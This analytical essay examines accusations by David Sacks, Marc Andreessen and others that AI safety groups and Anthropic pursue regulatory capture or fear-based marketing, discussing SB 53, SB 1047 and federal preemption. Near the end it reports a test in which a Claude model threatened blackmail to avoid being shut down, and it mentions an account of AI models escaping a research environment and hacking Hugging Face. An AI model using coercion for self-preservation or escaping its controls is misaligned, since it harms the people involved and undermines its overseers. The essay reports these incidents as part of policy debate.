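# Public criticism of AI safety organisations by industry and government-adjacent figures

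## The organisations, their critics and the laws in dispute

AI safety organisations are groups that say they work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Since 2023 investors, technology executives, White House advisers and defence officials, most of them American, have publicly accused these groups of fear-mongering, hidden funding, secret coordination and cult-like belief. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called today's AI systems "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg,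 2025).

Regulatory capture means making or applying regulation to serve a regulated firm or industry instead of the public. Sacks used the phrase about a company, but he and others have made much the same criticism of charities, campaign groups and philanthropists, often in the same remarks.

### The accused

These bodies do quite different jobs, and an accusation that fits one may not fit the next.

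Some test AI systems or do research on them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what the most capable models can do without human help, including how long a task they can finish on their own. Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, works on ways to stop an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against its operators. Neither sells a model. In August 2026 the two published a 91-page investigation of that summer's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* treats their report as one step in a premeditated campaign. (The Review is a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987.)

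Advocacy groups openly try to change laws and company behaviour. Encode appears most often in these disputes. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15, according to a sympathetic interview by Zershaaneh Qureshi, and it had three staff when Fortune (2025) wrote about its quarrel with OpenAI. The Midas Project, a watchdog, tracks the conduct of AI companies and campaigned over OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are older and better known, mainly for public statements they issued in 2023. The institute called for a pause in training the largest models, and the center warned in a single sentence that AI might cause human extinction.

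A few funders support many of these groups. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs grants largely on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Funding and advocacy overlap, as Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in its own name and which the Stanford Review lists among Encode's financial supporters.

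Anthropic differs from the nonprofits because it sells AI models. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the company's annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026. Critics attack Anthropic on the same grounds they use against the nonprofits, because its leaders warn about the same dangers and support some of the same laws. But they can also point to an obvious motive, since the company might profit from regulation. When critics attack an evaluator that has no product, they have to look for a motive elsewhere, usually in its donors or its beliefs.

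### The critics

Marc Andreessen, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was an early critic. In June 2023 he published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, which divided people who warn about AI into sincere believers and those who stand to profit. His firm owns stakes in AI start-ups, which could lose value if rules make models more expensive to build or release.

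Among companies, Nvidia has the clearest interest. It makes the chips on which developers train and run their models, so slower development would probably reduce its sales. OpenAI's position is less clear, because it has both made and faced accusations within a single year. In the same week as Sacks's post, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly questioned who backed some of its nonprofit critics. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that safety groups took both men's remarks as attempts to intimidate them. Yet OpenAI reportedly took $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in warning about the technology in September 2026.

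With Sacks the dates matter, because he made nearly the same charge from inside the government in 2025 and from outside it in 2026:

- On 5 December 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, named him White House "AI and crypto czar", as Fortune (2024) reported.
- On 23 January 2025 Trump signed an order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), that gave the holder of this post (formally the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto) a co-chair's seat on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.
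- On 26 March 2026 Sacks said that he was leaving the czar's post, having reached the end of his time as a special government employee. Nandita Bose of Reuters explained that US rules limit such employees to 130 days of work in any twelve months; the cap applies to days worked, which is how the appointment could run for more than a year.

He kept the council seat, so when he repeated the regulatory capture charge in August 2026 he was no longer czar but was still a presidential adviser. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes him as having direct access to the president. Bose also identifies him as a partner at Craft Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded in 2017, and he co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog hostile to him, accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of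 steering AI policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive AI and crypto investments.

Several other people with large stakes in AI sit on the same council. The White House announced its first 13 members in March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) found that almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies and only one was a university scientist. Andreessen, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are all members. They remain private citizens with businesses to run, but they also speak with some government standing, so a few critics belong to both "industry" and "government".

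Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, have a different interest because their department buys AI and wants to decide for itself how to use it. Hegseth was objecting as a customer as well as on ideological grounds when he complained that the other side had tried to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

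Some critics have no known financial stake in AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction exaggerates what AI products can do and draws attention away from harms those products already cause. Both criticise the industry as harshly as they criticise the safety organisations, so dismissing all criticism as lobbying does not answer their arguments.

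### Effective altruism and the legal forms

Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how time and money can do the most good. Forlini traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. It spread through universities in the 2010s with causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Some adherents became "longtermists", who hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and many of them came to worry most about AI. Some took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and EA donors paid for much of the early research on AI safety. The movement's reputation suffered badly when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted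 of fraud. EA has members and pledges but no central body that directs everyone who shares its ideas, and many people who worry about AI do not belong to it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to EA, but that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

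The money in these disputes moves through three American legal forms. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxes. It may lobby within limits but may not campaign for or against a candidate. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely and do some election work, so long as elections are not its main business, and it need not name its donors publicly. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must disclose its donors. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the people who supplied the money may never be named. This is the usual route for "dark money". Sometimes the original donor is known anyway. The Stanford Review describes a super PAC called Jobs and Democracy that gets most of its funds from a 501(c)(4), Public First, which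 gets most of its funds from Anthropic. The other side raises similar or larger sums. Basu reports that Sacks has given his blessing to an operation of more than $100 million to punish candidates who favour tougher AI rules.

### The laws

Four measures come up again and again.

- **SB 1047** was a California bill of 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm and answer in court if they did not; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
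- **SB 53**, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a milder California law that imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers.
- **The RAISE Act** is New York's law on large AI developers, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which covers safety plans and the reporting of serious incidents.
- **Federal preemption** is a federal law or order that would block states from making or enforcing AI laws of their own.

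Encode helped to draft SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly before it passed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. That support is the immediate background to Sacks's post, in which he also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These figures cover all kinds of AI bills, so they are a poor guide to how many came from safety organisations.

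By late November 2026, no federal measure had yet preempted state AI laws. Supporters of preemption had an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Trump's order pressures states without repealing their laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In Congress, much of the argument is about whether a national standard should be a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which leaves stronger state laws standing. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, began closer to a ceiling. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, was rewriting it as a floor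 after her party won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models; the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction. |
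| June 2023 | Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*. |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047. |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. |
| September–October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53; Encode accuses OpenAI of using subpoenas to intimidate it; Sacks answers Clark. |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws; Hochul signs the RAISE Act. |
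| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a single national standard; Sacks leaves the czar's post. |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's models break out of a controlled research environment and hack Hugging Face, in Kahn's account. |
| September 2026 | Amodei and Altman call for slower development; Trump calls fears of AI catastrophe a hoax, and his officials attack EA by name. |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress, as Lau and colleagues report. |

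### Three questions to keep apart

People on every side of these disputes tend to answer one of three questions and act as though they had answered all three: whether a claim is true, whether the speaker has an interest, and whether that interest bears on the claim.

It helps to separate the parts of Sacks's charge against Anthropic that concern public facts from his claim about its motives. Sacks invests in technology companies, and regulation could cost such companies money, so he has an interest. His investments don't change the fact that Anthropic supported SB 53, or which companies the law burdens, which anyone can check by reading it. Motives are less well documented, so readers rely more on Sacks's judgement when he claims to know why Anthropic acted as it did, and they have good reason to ask what he stands to gain.

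Clark's company, Anthropic, sells the systems he finds frightening, so it is reasonable to wonder whether a speech about mysterious creatures is good for business. But he did cite evidence for his claim in that speech that one of Anthropic's models showed more signs of knowing its own situation than earlier ones. The evidence was in a technical document that the company had published with the model. Sceptics can read it, though Anthropic ran the tests itself.

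A speaker's interests matter most when the claim can't be checked. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on *All-In* that people he trusted had told him Amodei had said something to the effect that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker named no source, and Anthropic could hardly prove that Amodei never said it, so outsiders can only weigh one interested party's word against another's.

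The nonprofits have interests too, even those with nothing to sell. An evaluator whose donors fear catastrophe may find it easier to raise money when catastrophe looks likely. That justifies scrutinising how METR gets its numbers, which it explains publicly, but not dismissing the numbers without reading them.

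## Whether safety rules amount to regulatory capture

David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, a term with a fairly exact meaning in economics. Scholars use it only when the public has lost out and the industry caused the loss. In arguments on X, it often means only that a company favours a rule and might profit from it.

### What counts as capture

The idea is usually traced to the Chicago economist George Stigler. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An industry with enough political power can ask the state for money, control over who enters the business, measures against substitute products, or help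 with fixing prices. Stigler thought that control over entry was usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy would soon attract new firms to share it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

One of Stigler's cases involves a rule that looked like ordinary public protection. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Heavy trucks do damage roads, but railways were also losing short-haul freight to trucks. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where the roads were better, where farmers owned more trucks, and where the average rail haul was longer, so that trucks were less of a threat to railways. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Stopping at a second station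 doesn't make a truck wear out a road faster, so the lower limit makes sense only as protection for railways. Anyone who suspects capture elsewhere can look for similar clauses.

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) criticises writers for seeing capture behind almost any regulatory failure and treating a plausible story as proof. Its example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railways, because the new federal commission could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss argue that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

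Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, is stricter. The public interest must lose to the industry's interest, the industry must have intended this, and its actions must have changed the regulation or how officials apply it. The change must also be consistent or repeated, so one bad clause would not be enough. Capture comes in degrees, and in a ProMarket article Carpenter suggests one way to measure it: treat the statutes Congress has passed as the public interest and see whether policy has drifted from them. This works when an agency neglects its duties, but it is less useful when the accusation concerns the statute itself, as it does with California's AI laws.

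Ordinary lobbying doesn't meet this definition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies often know things regulators need to know, and that a company that persuades lawmakers to pass a good law has not captured them. The paper also counts lobbying to weaken rules as a possible route to capture, while most people arguing about AI think only of lobbying to tighten them.

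Regulatory capture is often confused with an idea the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. He wrote that "Baptists and bootleggers" may both want a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists because they think drinking is wrong and the bootleggers because it closes legal shops. The bootleggers also benefit from the Baptists' respectable argument, which they could never make themselves, but the two groups need not conspire. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen applied these names to sincere believers in AI regulation and those who would profit from it. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and identified them as chief executives who would gain if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors.

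This is the only version of the charge that could apply to most AI safety organisations. METR and Encode, for example, do not sell AI models, so no rule could shield them from competition. At most, they could be "Baptists" whose campaigning helps a company make a profit it already wanted. Critics who accuse "the safety lobby" of capture therefore also have to identify a "bootlegger", the company that would profit, and since 2025 they have nearly always named Anthropic.

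### Sacks and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

Jack Clark's October 2025 essay, which set off the quarrel, is alarming in tone but asks for fairly modest policies. Clark told readers to demand economic data if they worried about jobs, monitoring of the companies' platforms if they worried about children, and published details if they worried about AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended. A suspicious reader could still point to his remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things".

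Sacks's post of 14 October criticised more than the essay. He called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups, Pietsch reported. According to 404 Media, he was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its support for SB 53, the California transparency law. Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", since the company agreed with the administration on many things. He said he had backed a state law only because Congress was slow, and would have preferred a federal one. The Decoder also reports that he compared AI with food, medicine and aircraft, which all carry labels. He thought simple disclosure now would make a harsh reaction later, like the one against nuclear power, less likely.

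A week after Sacks's post, Dario Amodei published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a defence agreement worth up to $200 million, and stressed that the company had opposed only one provision of the budget bill, the ban on state laws. In response to the point about start-ups, he wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that harming them "makes no sense for us".

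Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks had repeated the accusation several times by June 2026, and in August he made it again on *All-In*. Gavin Baker, the investor whose hearsay about Amodei started that round of criticism, accused Anthropic of a "maximalist" vision in which only it and the US government would decide who could use very powerful AI. In Kahn's summary, Sacks added that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, which would remove start-ups and open-source models from the market.

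Amodei's fullest answer on the subject appeared on X on 15 August. He objected to a Silicon Valley shorthand in which regulation always means capture and capture always means concentrated power. He wrote that courts can also be stuffy and elitist, but that they protect weak people better than mob justice does. He claimed that Anthropic tried hard to make proposals that slow down the leading AI companies and help smaller ones. Ma (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that he also conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, though he blamed this on the enormous computing resources that the best models need rather than on regulation.

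Sacks replied that any agency for AI would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He said the approval process would delay models while China, which would not adopt the same constraints, moved ahead. In his summary, which Amodei might also accept, Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while Sacks thinks it is too powerful to centralise.

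### The accusation taken apart

To turn this into a charge of capture, Sacks needs four claims to be true:

1. Anthropic seeks rules for AI.
2. Those rules cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic.
3. Anthropic seeks the rules because of that advantage.
4. The public ends up worse off.

Anthropic does seek regulation. It backed SB 53, wants a federal transparency standard, and has argued for government testing of the most capable models before release. Sacks's claim that it is "principally responsible" for state AI bills is less well supported. Those bills cover a wide range of subjects, and his post gave no evidence that Anthropic was behind more than a handful of them.

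### Who bears the cost

The two California measures in the dispute provide a test of whether the rules cost rivals more. The table describes the version of SB 1047 that reached Governor Newsom. Both measures use a count of arithmetic operations to decide which models are large enough to be covered.

| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training cost; also modified versions that took at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations and over $10 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later modifications |
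| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| Main duties | Written safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that benefits probably outweighed costs | Supported it |
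| OpenAI | Opposed | Could "live with it" after passage |
| Google and Meta | Opposed | No public support before passage |
| Andreessen Horowitz and start-up groups | Opposed; the start-up incubator Y Combinator organised a letter from founders | Andreessen Horowitz argued for federal rules in place of state ones |

A start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would have to increase that revenue twenty-five-fold before SB 53 imposed its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Amodei described the law as exempting such companies altogether, which slightly overstates the exemption. A small company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to publish a basic report about it and tell the state about serious incidents.

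But a start-up that size would struggle to afford to train such a model. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If a developer gets 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, or seven years of the start-up's revenue. The company would need very rich investors, and even then SB 53 would mostly require paperwork.

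SB 1047 was riskier for start-ups because it had no revenue test. A company with $20 million in sales and a few hundred million in venture capital could have spent more than $100 million on a model, which would have given it the same duties as Google. It could also have been covered for modifying another company's large model, if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. On the same assumptions about chips, that many operations would cost about $42 million, so the computing threshold would have been harder to reach than the spending one. Very few start-ups spend that much on one model, but those few are the most likely to become serious competitors to Anthropic.

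So the claim that these laws burden start-ups is mostly false for SB 53 and partly true for SB 1047. The companies' behaviour also fits Andreessen's story badly. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta, the firms best placed to be his "bootleggers", opposed SB 1047, the bill that on his account would have protected them. Anthropic wavered. Amodei later called the company "ambivalent" about the bill and wrote that it had objected to the low threshold. In its letter of July 2024, Anthropic had also asked legislators to drop a planned state agency for frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it wants a DMV for AI.

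A better argument about costs concerns large rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs then barely change while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so SB 53 required little new work from it and more from any large developer without such a policy. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published comparable documents by early 2025, so the advantage looks small.

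### Why Anthropic wants rules

Motive is the hardest part to prove, and critics usually infer it from who stands to gain. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, notes that Amodei has a lot of money at stake and concludes that stricter rules would probably entrench his company. His financial stake is a fair reason for suspicion, but Carpenter and Moss would class it with Olney's letter, as evidence that makes capture plausible without proving why Anthropic acted.

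Amodei's claim that the company deliberately proposes rules that hurt its business is no more conclusive, because any company would say so. The exemption for small firms in SB 53 is better evidence against regulatory capture. Anthropic would hardly have proposed exempting small firms if it had wanted to keep them out. Anthropic itself was not exempt, because its revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his statement, fourteen times the limit.

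This would not have entirely convinced Stigler, who observed that small firms tend to benefit from regulation because they have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received a quota worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, although the scheme as a whole limited foreign oil and kept prices up. A concession to small firms may be needed to get a law passed, so on its own it doesn't establish that the large firms wanted nothing for themselves. However, SB 53 has nothing like the Texas rule about railway stations, as no clause in it makes sense only as a way to increase Anthropic's profits.

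Some people doubt that AI companies need regulation to keep competitors out. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the price of entry already excludes nearly everyone. Another interviewee said in early 2024 that AI developers had little to protect because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. This second reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's revenue is now running at tens of billions of dollars a year.

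*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, partly because interest groups might capture it. Yet it acknowledges that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing ones. It also expects many other groups to put pressure on an AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry, all of whom might want protection from AI. If so, groups outside the AI industry could capture a future regulator.

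I am wary of anyone who claims to know whether Anthropic is motivated by safety or self-interest, because the people who run a company can believe that its product is dangerous and also notice that a particular rule would suit them.

### Whether the public loses

A rule can favour large companies and still be worth having. Sam Peltzman, an economist who admired Stigler but thought he had overstated his case, gave two examples that Conversable Economist (2022) discusses. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective, as the US requires, costs a large manufacturer much less, relative to its size, than a small one. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many small banks out of business. Both sets of rules may have protected the public on balance. Anyone who shows only that regulation burdens small firms still has to compare that burden with the benefit.

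Kahn makes the same point with restaurants. Food safety rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and few people there want to abolish kitchen inspections. The analogy works better for SB 53 than for a system in which companies need permission before they release a model, because restaurants can change their menus without waiting for an inspector. Sacks objects specifically to having to wait for approval.

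There is no agreed measure of the public interest in AI regulation. Wei and colleagues collected 14 different goals for regulation from 17 interviews with experts. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, and innovation and competitiveness came up much less often. Someone who thinks, like Sacks, that slower progress is the main danger will count a delay as a public loss even if it prevents some accidents, while someone who shares Clark's fears may want that delay.

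SB 53 is fairly easy to judge. It requires rich companies to publish documents that most of them already write, and it protects employees who report dangers. Whatever Anthropic's motive was, the law is capture only if the public loses from it, and critics have not shown such a loss. This reasoning doesn't automatically apply to SB 1047, whose audits and threat of lawsuits would have cost more, or to the testing system that Anthropic now supports.

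### The stronger version of the charge

Sacks would have a stronger case if he argued about where regulation is heading rather than about SB 53. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is unusually exposed to capture because the technology changes fast, the companies understand it much better than officials do, and a few of them hold most of the resources. Lawmakers know they lack expertise, so they turn to experts, who tend to work for the dominant companies. On this view, capture starts with a mild law, and the harm comes later through changes that few voters notice.

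One such change would be a lower threshold. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold number of operations from 2027, but not the $100 million minimum. SB 53 leaves the decision to legislators, with yearly advice from the state's technology department. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time even if nobody amends the law. The revenue test exempts them from most of SB 53's duties, but a future legislature could remove it, and Anthropic's support for the test in 2025 would not bind anyone.

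I think the worry about who writes the standards is more serious. In his August post Amodei endorsed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the private organisation, funded by American stockbrokers, that writes and enforces many of their rules under government supervision. Such a body might employ better experts than a government department could afford. But if Anthropic and Google DeepMind help design the tests, their engineers will know years ahead what a model needs to pass, and their existing methods will tend to define good practice. Several people whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were already worried in 2024 that companies' voluntary policies were setting the agenda for regulation in this way. One of them compared debating technical details with AI companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

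Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the obvious cheap substitute for paying Anthropic or OpenAI. Stigler listed the suppression of substitutes among the things industries want from governments, giving the example of butter producers, who would like to get rid of margarine. Amodei writes that he wants rules which "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks, and that the testing he favours would be lighter for models behind the frontier. Even so, identical tests would affect the two kinds of developer differently. Anthropic can fix or withdraw a model after a problem appears, but a developer cannot recall weights it has released, so regulators may reasonably demand more of it beforehand.

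Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and this fact supports both sides. It is a real safety reason to treat open-weight models more strictly, and it is also why strict treatment would help Anthropic's business. Road damage could not explain the Texas truck rule, which made it recognisable as protection for incumbents. Safety could explain a limit on open-weight models whether or not the limit also protected incumbents. Judging whether it did would depend on details such as whether officials demand the same evidence of danger from closed models and whether a developer can appeal to someone who doesn't work for a competitor. As long as Anthropic supports testing only in outline, neither Sacks nor Amodei can show whether the rules would be fair.

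### Preemption under the same test

Most of the AI industry has instead lobbied for federal preemption. If capture includes weakening rules, as Wei and colleagues argue, that lobbying deserves the same scrutiny as Anthropic's support for SB 53.

Trade groups' own statements show that part of the industry seeks preemption. Amodei claims that early in 2026 most of the industry wanted to block all state regulation with no apparent federal approach to replace it, but he competes with the companies he describes. The industry also has far more lobbyists than its opponents. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the people lobbying on AI in Washington in 2023. They add that companies which praise regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

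If Congress overrode SB 53, nearly all the relief would go to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, because the law requires little of anyone else. But states pass many other AI laws, and fifty different sets of requirements would hurt a start-up with one lawyer more than they would hurt Google. This is the best argument for preemption, and it is a public-interest argument. Anthropic accepts a version of it, since Amodei also prefers one national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

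The critics' motives are as unclear as Anthropic's. Investors in AI companies save money if states can't regulate those companies, but many of these investors also sincerely believe that state laws would help China. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* accused Sacks himself of capture because of his technology investments. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had questioned the sincerity of companies and investors, including Andreessen, whose accusations of capture served their own interests.

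Whether the public would lose depends on what replaces the state laws. The ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025 offered no federal rules in exchange. If advanced AI needs any rules at all, it is hard to see how the public would have gained from that. A national standard as strong as California's would reduce companies' paperwork without weakening public protection.

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would bring about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed attempts to gain an advantage over competitors. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so it may have leaned towards people who wanted regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab in Ireland, also treats the large AI companies as a group that shapes regulation to suit itself, and compares their methods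 with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. These researchers use "capture" in almost the opposite sense to Sacks.

Attempts to measure industry influence directly have produced less dramatic results. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The opposite would be expected if companies were controlling what officials know by burying them in technical material. Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are an unlikely means of capture. Capture could still happen through private channels. In 13 of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, interviewees named direct advocacy, which includes dinners and closed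 meetings, as one of the industry's main ways of influencing policy, and no public docket records what people say there.

For now, preemption fails the strict test because Congress hasn't enacted it. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews didn't think companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warned against declaring capture while the debate was still going on. That warning applies to the industry's opponents as much as to Sacks. A federal law that cancelled SB 53 and replaced it with a weaker standard written by the companies would be a much stronger candidate for regulatory capture than anything either side has obtained so far.

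## Whether warnings about AI are a sales technique

Critics also accuse AI companies of spreading fear to make money directly, by impressing customers, investors and journalists. A company could do this without seeking regulatory capture, since it would work even if no government ever passed a law. The Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that Sam Altman said in 2023 that "we face existential risk". OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, so if he was exploiting fear, it wasn't to get that law passed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that visions of AI catastrophe strengthen calls for unregulated progress, which is the opposite of what David Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting.

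Charities such as the Center for AI Safety have no product to sell, so this accusation applies to them only indirectly, in the claim that their warnings give AI companies free publicity.

### Sacks, Altman and the Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was too dangerous to release widely because it could find unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, as part of a programme to repair such flaws before criminals found them. On 10 April All-In, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, discussed the decision in a segment titled "serious or marketing stunt?" (All-In, 2026). Sacks had announced his departure from the White House czar's post two weeks earlier.

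He argued that Anthropic had a pattern of using "scare tactics" and "fear-mongering" to market new products, according to Synopstream, an automated summary of the episode. Another automated summary, *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's Influence* (2026), lists his examples as the 2019 launch of GPT-2, an early language model, and a study in which a model resorted to blackmail. He conceded that the worry about Mythos was more legitimate, since a model that writes better code should find more bugs. His co-host Chamath Palihapitiya called the decision "mostly theater" but agreed that everyone had to take it seriously. The investor Brad Gerstner defended Anthropic. His firm has stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to StationLM's page on the episode.

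GPT-2 is an awkward example to use against Anthropic, because OpenAI built it and Anthropic did not exist in 2019, although Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time. OpenAI said GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway, and the Straits Times columnist writes that nothing happened except that people grew more curious about the company. GPT-2 is a fair example of a warning that did not come true, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew the warning was exaggerated.

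Anthropic announced the results of the blackmail study in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The model had tried to use blackmail to avoid being shut down (Fortune, 2025). Researchers had invented an office, planted emails showing that an engineer planned to replace the model and was having an affair, and left the model few options besides accepting replacement or threatening him. The test showed that the model could choose blackmail under that pressure, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

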